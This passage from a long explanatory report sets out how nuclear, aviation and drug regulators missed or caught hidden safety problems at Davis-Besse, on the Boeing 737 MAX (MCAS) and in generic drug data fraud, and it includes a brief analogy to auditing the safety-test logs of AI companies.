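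The residents' superiors made similar mistakes. While planning inspections for the 2000 shutdown, regional managers read reports about recurring leaks at the plant, but they didn't send anyone to check whether the company had carried out its plan to fix them. They considered Davis-Besse a good performer and were busy with plants that seemed worse. Headquarters had written to the industry about boric acid corrosion in 1988 and cracked nozzles in 1997, but it hadn't added either problem to the inspection program. The NRC task force concluded that each symptom revealed little by itself, and that nobody at the agency had considered them together.

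ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant* reports that in November 2001 the NRC set aside an order it had been preparing to shut an Ohio nuclear plant by December 31, and let the plant run until February 16, 2002. The Inspector General blamed the delay largely on staff concern about the owner's finances, in a report that the NRC's chairman sharply criticized.

Rust first appeared on the filters almost three years before workers found the cavity. Nearly all of the delay therefore came after people had seen symptoms of the damage. Nobody worked out from those symptoms what was happening, and workers discovered the damage only because a nozzle moved during a repair.

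The NRC responded partly with training. Inspectors had to read and sign off on material about boric acid and a lesson on keeping a questioning attitude, which drew on the investigation of the *Columbia* space shuttle accident. The experience of the plant's own staff suggests that such training may not be enough. Two other changes more directly addressed the failure to connect the symptoms. Inspectors would examine three to six problems in depth at each plant every year, and residents would report twice a year on trends in equipment problems.

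### The 2026 cut in inspection hours

On March 25, 2026, the NRC's commissioners approved the largest change to the inspection program since it took its current form in 2000. The NRC (2026) estimated that baseline inspection hours would fall by 38%. The staff had proposed the following hours per site per year:

| Area | Before | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
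| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Performance data, corrective action and events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

*Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) sets out two changes the commissioners made to this plan. The staff wanted a 175-hour engineering inspection every year, but the commissioners reduced it to once every three years. They also kept the team inspection of each plant's corrective action program, which the staff had wanted to abolish, though it will now take place every three years with two fewer inspectors. *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes* (Obadina and Siwy) estimates that this inspection will average 35 hours a year. If nothing else changed, the total would be about 1,160 hours, a cut of about 42%.

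Political pressure explains part of the decision. The 2024 ADVANCE Act required the NRC to find ways to make its inspections more efficient, and a May 2025 executive order from President Trump told it to reduce unnecessary burdens on the industry. But the staff also had evidence that plants had become safer. Events that could have led toward a serious accident had fallen by about 60% in 25 years, and since 2020 reactors had shut down abruptly about half as often as in the early 2000s, while inspection hours were only about 7% lower than in 2000. The staff also argued that some inspections found very little. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told colleagues that security, radiation and emergency inspections "don't yield a lot of safety benefit", because companies now managed those areas well.

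The figures for accidents and shutdowns are more convincing than the number of findings, because inspectors find fewer problems when they inspect less. Findings reached a low in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and rose again afterwards. King acknowledged this problem and relied mainly on the other data. But national averages can hide one badly run plant, such as Davis-Besse, which the NRC thought well of while its reactor lid was corroding.

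Several people inside the agency objected. Region III, the office that had supervised Davis-Besse, declined to endorse the staff's proposal. The NRC employee who spoke to Nilsen didn't expect the cuts to cause another major accident, but thought inspectors would miss things and more staff would leave. The staff's own list of disadvantages included missing hidden defects and taking longer to notice early signs of declining safety.

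Two commissioners voted for the plan with reservations. Crowell, in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, found the comparison with 2000 somewhat misleading because inspection hours had risen to nearly 2,400 between 2007 and 2012 and then fallen. He also recalled that, before Three Mile Island, the NRC had concentrated on licensing new plants and paid too little attention to running ones. He feared it could repeat the mistake as companies apply to build new types of reactor. Marzano (2026), in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, warned that the NRC would rely more on companies to find and correct their own deficiencies.

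That reliance is risky if companies' records are incomplete. The commissioners also raised the threshold for documenting minor problems, so some will now appear only in a plant's corrective action database. Employees at Davis-Besse did not always enter problems in the database, partly because they already had too much work and the company often assigned the repair to whoever had reported the problem.

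Outside critics were divided over the cuts. Stephen Burns, a former NRC chairman, said reducing inspections was not wrong in itself but the agency had to check the results carefully. Allison Macfarlane, another former chair, pointed to Japan, where regulators had let the owner of the Fukushima plant largely police itself before the 2011 meltdowns. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) criticized a related decision to phase out the mock terrorist attacks that the NRC runs at every plant.

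### What the cut means for residents

NRC officials told CNN that the cuts would not affect on-site inspectors. Each plant will keep at least two, but their work will change. Under the staff's plan, residents would spend 232 fewer hours a year at each site on baseline inspections. They would no longer have separate procedures for flood protection, heat exchangers or plant modifications, and would check the important parts of these during other inspections. The plan would also reduce the hours for the boric acid corrosion review, which the NRC strengthened after Davis-Besse.

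In return, residents would help with work that regional specialists used to do. The staff expected them to spend 40 to 80 hours a year on the engineering inspection, although that figure should now be lower because the inspection will be less frequent. They would spend another 60 hours on areas such as security, emergency preparedness and the storage of used fuel. In their remaining time they would fill in for absent colleagues or help when a plant had problems.

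This should give residents more freedom to pursue concerns at their own plant, which Crowell welcomed. But it also requires generalists to replace some of the specialists they depend on. At Davis-Besse, an inspector who knew about boric acid might have recognized the rust, but more time on site would not necessarily have helped. Marzano worried about the extra burden, and the commissioners told the staff to train residents where needed. Experts may also be harder to reach. The NRC had a net loss of about 500 employees between July 2024 and June 2026, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2026).

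The NRC plans to review the new program's effects by December 2028, and its staff can restore inspections if safety declines significantly.

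## Why the FAA did not know how the 737 MAX flight software had changed

When the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, its engineers relied largely on documents that Boeing had written, and Boeing employees approved many of them on the agency's behalf. In 2016 Boeing changed a piece of flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), so that it could push the aircraft's nose down much further. Key FAA engineers did not learn of the change until after the first 737 MAX crash, in October 2018. That crash and a second one killed 346 people.

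### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

The FAA delegated much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing under a program called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Boeing employees acting as authorized representatives made the compliance findings for the agency.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that about 1,500 people worked in Boeing's ODA organization. The FAA office that supervised them, the Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office, had 45 employees, including 24 engineers. It assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft program, and some of them were new engineers with limited experience. The office had to audit Boeing's representatives and also evaluate the parts of each design that the FAA had not delegated to Boeing.

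Most aviation regulators delegate some of this work, and the review team didn't consider extensive delegation dangerous in itself, as long as the FAA stayed involved. But on the 737 MAX, the FAA handed over more and more of the work. Boeing divided the project into certification plans, each explaining how it would show that a part of the aircraft met the rules. The FAA had delegated 28 of 87 plans in late 2013, 79 of 91 three years later, and all 91 by March 2017, according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, an article on a 2020 report by the Transportation Department's internal watchdog. The Joint Authorities Technical Review described the same trend but put the initial share somewhat higher, at about 40%.

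The newspaper's description of this as "virtual self-certification" is slightly exaggerated, because FAA pilots still flew the aircraft, FAA staff decided how much training airline pilots would need, and the FAA issued the certificate on March 8, 2017.

Boeing's procedures also made it hard for its representatives to talk to the FAA. A representative with a concern first had to try to resolve it within the ODA organization. They could contact FAA engineers directly only to clarify an agreed method of showing compliance, and then had to give the ODA organization a summary of the conversation. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

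The FAA's certification engineers judge designs, while its principal inspectors oversee production, checking that the factory builds each aircraft to the approved design. A principal inspector could have spent every day at the 737 assembly line without learning that Boeing had redesigned MCAS, because the new version was part of the design the factory was supposed to build.

### What MCAS was for

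The 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled. Without MCAS, it might have failed the FAA's handling requirements in tight turns at high speed. MCAS made the pilot's control column feel right by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the surface at the tail that tilts the nose up or down.

MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had one of these sensors on each side, but MCAS used only one. If that sensor wrongly showed that the nose was too high, MCAS would push the nose down during normal flight.

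Boeing wanted to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. According to the minutes of a June 2013 meeting, if the company emphasized MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". Employees agreed to describe it as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system that also moved the stabilizer, and an authorized representative concurred. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found no evidence that this person told the FAA about this.

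Boeing had agreed to discount each 737 MAX it delivered to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required pilots of the earlier 737 to train in a simulator before flying the new one. Southwest had 200 firm orders, so a decision by a few FAA officials could cost Boeing $200 million or more.

### The redesign of March 2016

During flight testing, Boeing found that the 737 MAX also handled unacceptably at low speed as it approached a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift. Boeing decided to extend MCAS to cover this. The stabilizer has less effect at low speed, so the new version of MCAS could move it by about 2.5 degrees at a time, up from about 0.6. MCAS could also activate again if the sensor still showed a high angle.

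Two of the program's leaders approved the redesign on March 30, 2016. Within hours, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual, which explains the aircraft's systems to pilots. An FAA official agreed, believing that MCAS still worked as originally designed. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

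Boeing recorded important information about MCAS in internal coordination sheets and revised its assessment of what could happen if the system malfunctioned, but it sent neither the sheets nor the revised assessment to the FAA. It also did not update the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to say that MCAS now worked at low speed. The safety assessment therefore described an earlier design, and an FAA engineer could not have discovered that by reading it more carefully. Inspectors at some drug factories have found a different problem, falsified records.

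The documents the FAA did receive were hard to piece together. Many were revisions of documents for the previous 737, and the description of MCAS was scattered across several files. The FAA received only a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis, and it arrived when the aircraft was nearly ready for official flight tests, too late to influence the design.

American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* quotes the Inspector General's conclusion that FAA flight test staff did know about the redesign, but key engineers and the people responsible for training did not.

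| FAA staff | Knew about the redesign? | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Test pilots | Yes | Flew the aircraft in the last months of certification |
| Engineer reviewing the safety assessment | No | Recommended letting Boeing oversee approval of the system |
| Official responsible for the manual | No | Agreed to remove MCAS from it |
| Staff who set pilot training | No | Accepted training without a simulator |

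The FAA originally planned to review MCAS itself but delegated the final approval to Boeing late in the process, according to Insurance Journal's *Boeing Withheld Facts on Flight-Control System Blamed for 2 Fatal Crashes* (2020). The engineer who recommended the delegation might have objected if he had spoken to the test pilots.

Some of the last flight tests of the control system, in late 2016, used an older, weaker version of MCAS because Boeing was still updating the software, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*. The FAA had meanwhile concentrated on features it considered riskier, including the larger engines and the changes to the landing gear.

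### Decisions based on the old version

Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would respond within four seconds. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second for a pilot to recognize a fault and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, so the calculation was:

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

Boeing expected a pilot to cope easily with a stabilizer movement of about one degree. But MCAS could move the stabilizer the full 2.5 degrees in just over nine seconds, so a pilot who took ten seconds to respond would face the entire movement.

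Boeing had reason to doubt the four-second figure. In a November 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and called the result "catastrophic". At least six versions of the coordination sheets mentioned this finding. At least four authorized representatives knew about it, but none told the FAA. The House committee considered this inexcusable but acknowledged that the rules did not require Boeing to share the result.

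The FAA's guidance was weak too. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could find no studies supporting the four-second figure. The guidance applied to test pilots, who know exactly which fault to expect. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer to respond to abnormal events, even ones they were expecting.

The review team also questioned Boeing's estimate of how often MCAS would malfunction dangerously. Boeing had classed the malfunction as "hazardous", one level below catastrophic, so the probability could be no higher than 1 in 10 million per flight hour. To reach that figure, the company counted on the aircraft being in the relevant range of flight conditions only 1/1,000 of the time. The system itself could then fail much more often:

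1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

Boeing took the first number from guidance that, in the team's view, was meant for choosing test flights, not for calculations like this. The multiplication also makes sense only if a malfunction is harmless the rest of the time, but a faulty sensor could set off MCAS during an ordinary climb, as it did in both crashes.

After the redesign, Boeing did not repeat its analyses of how single and multiple failures would affect MCAS. In an earlier analysis, Boeing had found that a failed angle-of-attack sensor could be catastrophic but judged the risk acceptable because it considered such a failure extremely unlikely. Boeing treated that analysis as an internal document, so the FAA never reviewed it.

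The FAA's rules for new versions of old aircraft made the omission easier to miss because they focused on what the manufacturer had changed and the areas those changes affected. Boeing had not changed the angle-of-attack sensors, so the process did not require anyone to check whether they were reliable enough for the new software that depended on them.

In December 2015, a Boeing employee serving as an authorized representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, a representative raised concerns about the effect of faulty sensor readings, and another engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied that he did not think so, though he recognized that a pilot could end up fighting the system. The representative's concerns never reached the FAA.

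In August 2016, about five months after the redesign, the FAA provisionally decided that pilots of the earlier 737 could switch to the new one without simulator training. It estimated that they could complete the computer-based course in about two hours. Because MCAS was no longer in the manual, the FAA's training staff could not judge whether pilots needed to learn about it.

The review team believed closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. If the FAA's technical staff had understood MCAS, they would likely have required an issue paper, a document in which the agency and a manufacturer work out how to handle an unusual feature. The team thought this process would have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the control column.

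### Concealment or poor communication

The investigators agreed that important FAA staff did not understand MCAS, but they disagreed about why. The House report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, accused Boeing of a "culture of concealment" and blamed regulatory capture at the FAA. The Department of Transportation Inspector General's later audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, and put more of the blame on that process, including inadequate guidance and poor communication. The Joint Authorities Technical Review wrote that the FAA was "not completely unaware of MCAS", but that the information had gone in fragments to disconnected groups. But its members had not seen what Boeing's briefings to the FAA contained, so they could not judge how much those briefings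 had revealed.

The minutes of the 2013 meeting are strong evidence that Boeing wanted the FAA to pay less attention to MCAS. But the meeting took place almost three years before the redesign, so the minutes don't show that Boeing decided to hide the more powerful version. The FAA's test pilots also knew about that version, which would be odd if Boeing had been trying to hide it from the whole agency.

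Boeing may have concealed the change selectively. The FAA officials who set pilot training requirements, whose decisions could cost Boeing the most money, were among those who did not know about it. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived these officials about MCAS, although a jury acquitted one of the pilots in 2022.

Ordinary confusion still explains part of what happened. Boeing's chief project engineer, who approved the redesign, told the committee's staff that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. An FAA employee working inside Boeing could have asked him about the system and still misunderstood it. To find the problem, that employee would have needed access to the coordination sheets and enough knowledge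 of flight controls to compare them with the safety assessment.

### From the first crash to the grounding

On October 28, 2018, a faulty angle-of-attack sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warning messages in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabilizer or how they had regained control. The next day, another crew took off in the same aircraft and could not stop MCAS from pushing the nose down.

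| Date | Event | Days after first crash |
|---|---|---|
| October 29, 2018 | Lion Air flight 610 crashes, killing 189 people | 0 |
| November 7 | FAA issues an emergency directive to pilots | 9 |
| November 10 | Boeing describes MCAS in a message to airlines | 12 |
| December 11 | FAA staff present their estimate of future crashes | 43 |
| March 10, 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashes, killing 157 people | 132 |
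| March 13 | FAA grounds the 737 MAX in the United States | 135 |

The November directive told pilots what to do if the stabilizer moved by itself but did not name MCAS. FAA staff had mentioned the system in a draft and then deleted the reference. In December Boeing told the agency that it had not repeated its failure analyses after the 2016 redesign. In January 2019 the FAA began its first detailed review of MCAS, which it never finalized. Some of its certification engineers said they first got a full picture of how the system worked during that review.

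FAA staff had already calculated in December that, without a fix, the 737 MAX fleet could suffer another 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing redesigned the software, with a target date of April 12, 2019. The agency repeatedly said it did not have the data to justify grounding the fleet.

If the fleet flew for 30 to 45 years, the estimated 15 crashes would average one every two or three years, so another crash within months did not seem likely. An official who expected a fix by April might have thought the risk of waiting was small. But the FAA could not predict from the average when the next crash would come, and the second came 33 days before the target date. Most people would also consider one fatal crash every two or three years from a known defect unacceptable, even if a fix was on the way.

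It is also unclear whether the estimate reached the people who needed it. In December 2019 the FAA's head of aviation safety told congressional staff that he was not familiar with the details of the analysis. Better access to Boeing would not have solved that problem, because the FAA had produced the analysis itself.

The second crash came 132 days after the first (the warning lead time), and the United States grounded the aircraft 135 days after the first (the halt delay), three days too late. China, the European Union and Canada had already grounded it. An inspector with access to Boeing's internal documents could have noticed the redesign more than two and a half years before the first crash, and the FAA could then have required changes before approving the aircraft.

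### Inspectors in the factories after 2024

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that covers an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX soon after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug so that others could repair rivets, and nobody had put back the four bolts that held it in place. Boeing had no record that anyone had removed them.

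The FAA grounded similar aircraft the next day. The decision was easier than in 2018 because the damage was obvious and airlines could check each plug for missing bolts. That month the FAA also stopped Boeing from raising production of the 737 MAX above 38 a month, and it sent more inspectors to Renton and to the Kansas factory of Spirit AeroSystems, which made the fuselages. Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told senators in June 2024 that the agency had been too hands-off and had relied too much on auditing paperwork.

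An inspector on the factory floor has a reasonable chance of noticing workers doing jobs out of order or failing to document them. Inspectors might also have caught an earlier fault in the 737 MAX by testing one of its alerts on a finished aircraft. The approved design included an alert to warn pilots if the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but a software error disabled it on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing discovered the error in August 2017, and an authorized representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert.

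Each new aircraft also needs its own FAA airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. Boeing's representatives used to issue these certificates for the FAA. The agency took over this job for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 the FAA allowed Boeing to resume issuing certificates, with the two alternating weeks. The following month it raised the 737 MAX production limit to 42 aircraft a month.

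The limit gave the FAA leverage that it normally loses once it has approved a design. Boeing needed permission to build more aircraft, so it had a strong incentive to fix the problems that inspectors found. But the FAA introduced the limit and sent extra inspectors to the factories at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of any improvement came from the extra inspectors.

More factory inspectors would not have uncovered the redesign of MCAS. The Department of Transportation's Inspector General made 14 recommendations after the crashes that came closer to addressing that problem. The FAA agreed to all of them, but the Inspector General's office still lists two as open. One is to update the FAA's rules for new versions of old aircraft so that they properly cover added technology. The other is to set clearer procedures for the group that evaluates pilot training, including written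 records of what it approves.

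## How drug inspectors found falsified data

The paperwork Boeing gave the FAA described an outdated version of MCAS. In the 1980s, several American generic drug makers went further and sent the FDA test results for drugs they had not made, and the agency's reviewers approved their applications. The fraud came to light after a rival company hired private detectives to find out why its applications were taking so long.

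### The generic drug scandal

A generic drug is a copy of a brand-name drug whose patent has expired. Its maker doesn't have to repeat the original clinical trials but must show that the copy is bioequivalent, meaning that it releases the same amount of the active ingredient into the blood at about the same speed. To test this, a laboratory gives volunteers both drugs and compares their blood samples. If a company secretly sends the laboratory the brand-name drug instead of its own, the laboratory compares the brand-name drug with itself, and the generic is almost certain to pass.

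Bolar and Vitarine, two New York companies, both passed off SmithKline's blood-pressure drug Dyazide as their own version in tests for the FDA. A Vitarine employee cracked open another company's capsules, had the contents tested and sent the FDA the results as if the drug were Vitarine's, according to IRE, an association of investigative journalists, summarizing a 1989 *Wall Street Journal* article. Between February 1988 and April 1989, Bolar sold more than $65 million of its version and Vitarine more than $10 million, according to *Bolar, Vitarine and Execs Raisfeld and Jordan Indicted* in the Pink Sheet, a drug industry newsletter.

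Other companies bribed FDA staff. Charles Chang, a supervisory chemist, took more than $78,000 in illegal gratuities, Pink Sheet reported. He assigned applications to reviewers and could choose a fast or a slow one, which mattered because the first generic on the market could win many of the customers.

Mylan, a company in Pittsburgh, believed this had put it at a disadvantage. It applied to sell a version of the drug clonidine in November 1984. The FDA passed the application through three reviewers, the second and third of whom each started over, and did not approve it until June 1987. Par, a competitor, had received its approval in November 1985, and a grand jury later indicted one of Par's former vice presidents for bribing an FDA official. According to Pink Sheet, Mylan's chairman told Congress that Chang had instructed his staff to lose the company's files and invent excuses for delay.

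In 1987 Mylan hired private detectives. One of them searched Chang's trash and found evidence that he had accepted furniture and a free trip from a company called American Therapeutics, according to the Associated Press' *Generic Drug Industry Still Facing Fallout Of Probe* (1992). The prosecutor later said the case would have been difficult to bring if Chang had been more careful about what he threw away. In June 1988 Mylan took its evidence to a House subcommittee chaired by John Dingell. The subcommittee referred the criminal allegations to the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department.

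FDA inspectors found problems at 10 of 12 generic drug makers that the agency suspected of violations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Only 2 of 12 Generic Drug Makers Found Free of Problems*. One company had changed how it processed the active ingredient of an epilepsy drug without telling the agency, and the change could have left patients with too little of the drug in their blood.

Some companies tried to deceive the inspectors too. Pink Sheet's *PharmaKinetics Former Chief Scientist Perkal Pleads Guilty* reports that a scientist at PharmaKinetics, the Maryland laboratory that had tested Bolar's drug, heard in June 1989 that Vitarine had switched samples and decided to check Bolar's. He then let two Bolar executives swap the capsules in the laboratory's stores just before FDA investigators visited. Par recalled its copy of another blood-pressure drug after a sample switch during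 an FDA inspection, according to Pink Sheet's *Par's Generic Version of Maxzide Recalled July 24 Due to Sample Switch*.

By July 1992, 29 people (five of them FDA employees) and eight companies had pleaded guilty or been convicted, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Follow-Up Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Generic Drug Approval Process*. The number of products involved is less clear. One Vitarine executive went to prison for making false statements and for substituting six brand-name drugs for the company's own. Par recalled three drugs. The FDA moved to withdraw its approval of two Bolar drugs and gave the inspector general information about four more.

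The FDA also tested the 30 leading generics, which made up 76% of the market, and found them safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report on Generic Drug Firms Finds Fraud but No ‘Poison Pills’*. So false data did not necessarily mean that a drug was dangerous. But the FDA had to test the drugs itself to find out, because it could no longer rely on the applications.

### Inspecting the factory before approving the drug

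Before the scandal, the FDA divided the work much as the FAA did. Chemists at headquarters read the applications, and field inspectors visited the factories. The inspectors usually could not see an application unless they borrowed the company's copy, so they were unlikely to notice if the factory's process differed from the one in the application.

Inspectors' findings didn't always influence approvals either. Mylan told Congress that in May 1986 inspectors had found significant manufacturing problems at a small company called Able Labs. The FDA approved one of Able's drugs in June 1987 and, by Mylan's account, did not inspect the company again until 1988.

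The FDA began its pre-approval inspection program in 1990. That year headquarters asked its district offices for 644 inspections, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Pre-Approval Inspections Result in 62% "Turndown" Rate*. The districts carried out 384 and recommended withholding approval after 237 of them. They cleared another 225 applications without a visit, based on what they already knew about the companies. Including those, the districts recommended against 39% of the applications they handled. Not all of these companies had committed fraud, and an FDA official said that about one inspection in three found serious manufacturing deficiencies.

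FDA's 1994 manual, *Pre-Approval Inspections/Investigations*, called the pre-approval inspection program an "authenticity check" on the data that agency scientists reviewed. It required an inspection for every new chemical compound and for generic versions of the 200 most-prescribed drugs, among others. Under the current manual, *Preapproval Inspections* (2026), staff first assess the risk and may accept records sent by the company, a remote evaluation or a foreign regulator's report instead of an inspection. If inspectors do go, they must audit the data.

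The manual also gives the lead inspector two business days after the visit to tell the agency about any concerns, and the field office at most 20 business days to recommend approving the drug or withholding approval. The company can't sell the drug in the meantime, so a slow decision at this stage does not expose patients to it.

### Suspending review of a company's other drugs

The FDA also had to decide what to do about a company's other applications when the company had lied in one. The agency later found that every company that had paid FDA employees had also submitted fraudulent data. When it found fraud or discrepancies in one application, it usually found more in others.

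FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities; Final Policy* (1991) allows the agency to stop the scientific review of a company's pending applications while it works out which data it can trust. The agency needs a pattern of wrongful conduct that raises a significant question about the data, but it does not have to prove intent to deceive, since careless work can also produce unreliable data. The FDA now calls this the Application Integrity Policy.

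Companies objected that this amounted to banning them from the market, which Congress had not authorized the FDA to do. The agency replied that it was only postponing its reviews and could still approve the drugs later. It could also keep reviewing an important new medicine while it checked the data. In 1992 Congress gave the FDA the power to ban people from working for drug companies, and by 1997 the agency had barred 38, according to an FDA article.

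The policy makes falsifying a single result much riskier. A company that cheats to get one drug approved a few months earlier may delay every other drug it has under review. But the threat deters companies only if inspectors have a reasonable chance of noticing the false result.

### How inspectors check the data

For years, FDA inspectors checked laboratory results mainly on paper. They carried out seven pre-approval inspections at Able Laboratories, one of the two companies that had come through the 1989 investigation without problems, and found no evidence of falsification. In 2005 an employee in Able's quality-control laboratory told the local FDA office that the company was falsifying data (McDowall, *Do You Understand FDA's Updated Approach to Pre-Approval Inspections*). Four inspectors then spent two months there, this time using the audit trail, the log in which laboratory software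 records what each user did. The company recalled more than 3,100 batches of drugs and went bankrupt (Spectroscopy, 2023).

The previous inspectors had visited the building where the evidence was stored on computers, but they had looked only at printouts. In response, the FDA rewrote its inspection manual, effective 2012, to make the data audit a separate objective.

Inspectors usually pick some important results from the application, such as how quickly a tablet dissolves or how much of an impurity it contains, and trace each one back to its origin rather than checking everything. The FDA distinguishes between two things an inspector needs to establish. Factual integrity means that the submitted number matches an original record. Contextual integrity means that the surrounding records support it, and in particular that the company hasn't left out tests that failed. A printout of a genuine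 passing test has factual integrity but lacks contextual integrity if the analyst ran the test five times and threw away the other four results.

| Record at the site | What the inspector checks | What might be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Raw instrument files | Does the reported number follow from the original measurement? | The company omitted failed runs |
| Audit trail | Who ran, changed or deleted a test, and when? | An analyst repeated a test until it passed |
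| Sample logs and notebooks | Did the laboratory have the sample on the day of the test? | Nobody ran the test |
| Batch records | Do the equipment, quantities and dates match other records? | The company made the batch differently, or somewhere else |
| Stock and shipping records | Had enough of each ingredient arrived? | The batch was smaller than reported, or never existed |

The stock check needs only simple arithmetic. Suppose a company reports that it made 100,000 tablets, each containing 50 milligrams of the active ingredient:

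100,000 × 50 mg = 5 kg

If the warehouse had received only 2 kg of the ingredient by that date, the company cannot have made the batch it described.

Bolar's application for its copy of Dyazide included a five-page typed production record for lot RD0054, the batch the company said it had used for the bioequivalence test. The record would have looked complete to a reviewer at headquarters. But FDA investigators who examined the company's records found that both active ingredients had arrived after Bolar had supposedly used them, according to Pink Sheet.

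Bolar then told the agency about a handwritten record, supposedly the original, which it had not included in the application. This record was one page long, left out many production steps and listed different lot numbers for the ingredients. The FDA learned that an employee had reportedly typed the longer version some time after the company made the batch, and that two others had filled in the missing parts and backdated it. The agency couldn't establish whether the laboratory had tested capsules from this lot. In November 1989, the FDA proposed to withdraw its approval, which it had granted more than two years earlier.

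This method works because a false result has to agree with many other records, often kept by different departments. It can still fail if the company falsifies those records too. FDA's *Post Approval Audit Inspections* (2003) recalls that some generic drug makers had falsified their purchasing and inventory records to cover up other false records. The method also depends on access to all the records. An inspector at an AI company could check a reported safety test in much the same way, but would need the logs of every run, including those the company chose not to report.

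### Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy was India's largest drug company and a major supplier of generics to the United States. In 2004 its head of research asked a manager, Dinesh Thakur, to find out how far the company could trust its own data. Thakur's team wrote an internal report describing fabricated data behind drugs that Ranbaxy sold in dozens of countries, and the head of research presented the findings to members of the board. Thakur resigned the following spring. In August 2005 he contacted the FDA, at first under a false name.

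| Date | Event | Time since Thakur contacted the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| August 2005 | Thakur contacts the FDA | 0 |
| February 2006 | Inspectors visit the Paonta Sahib and Dewas plants | 6 months |
| September 2008 | FDA blocks imports of more than 30 drugs from the two plants | 3 years, 1 month |
| February 2009 | FDA suspends review of applications that rely on Paonta Sahib data | 3 years, 6 months |
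| January 2012 | Ranbaxy agrees to a consent decree, a settlement enforced by a court | 6 years, 5 months |
| May 2013 | Ranbaxy pleads guilty | 7 years, 9 months |
| January 2014 | FDA stops a further plant, at Toansa, from supplying the US market | 8 years, 5 months |

Thakur supplied the company's own account of which data it had fabricated, which an inspector would have had great difficulty finding on a short visit. The inspectors then found evidence at the plants. They cited Paonta Sahib for poor record keeping and inadequate testing of how well its drugs lasted, according to IndustryWeek's *US Fines Indian Drug Giant Ranbaxy $500 Million*. They found similar problems at Dewas in 2006 and 2008.

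The findings from the first inspections did not prove fraud, and Ranbaxy continued to mislead the FDA afterward. To show how long a drug lasts, a manufacturer stores samples under controlled conditions and tests them at set intervals, often months apart. Ranbaxy later admitted that its annual reports for 2006 and 2007 gave the FDA false dates for some of these tests. It had run some tests weeks or months later than it claimed, and others on the same day or within a few days of each other when they should have been months apart. An inspector could detect this from the dates in the laboratory's original records, but not from a table of results in an annual report.

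Americans could buy newly imported drugs from the two plants for about three years after Thakur contacted the FDA, and for about four years after Ranbaxy's board members heard about the internal report. FDA inspectors visited both plants and saw the problems within six months of Thakur's contact, but the agency took another 31 months to ban the imports. Some of that time probably went into building a case that would stand up in court, but patients kept taking the drugs in the meantime. The ban did not remove drugs already in the country.

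The 2009 suspension covered only applications that relied on data from Paonta Sahib. In November 2011 the FDA still allowed Ranbaxy to sell the first generic version of the cholesterol drug Lipitor, which it made at a plant in New Jersey. The company's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felony charges in May 2013, as Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013) describes, and Ranbaxy agreed to pay $500 million. Thakur received about $48.6 million of this as a whistleblower. Few whistleblowers receive that much, and he received it almost eight years after he first wrote to the agency.

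At Toansa, inspectors seem to have found the problem without an insider. They discovered that staff had retested failing materials until they got acceptable results, and had not reported or investigated the failures. The inspection ended on January 11, 2014, and the FDA barred the plant's products on January 23. The agency could act within twelve days because Ranbaxy's consent decree had already given it the power to extend restrictions to other plants. At Paonta Sahib and Dewas, where it had no such agreement, the equivalent step took more than two and a half years.

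### Announced and unannounced visits

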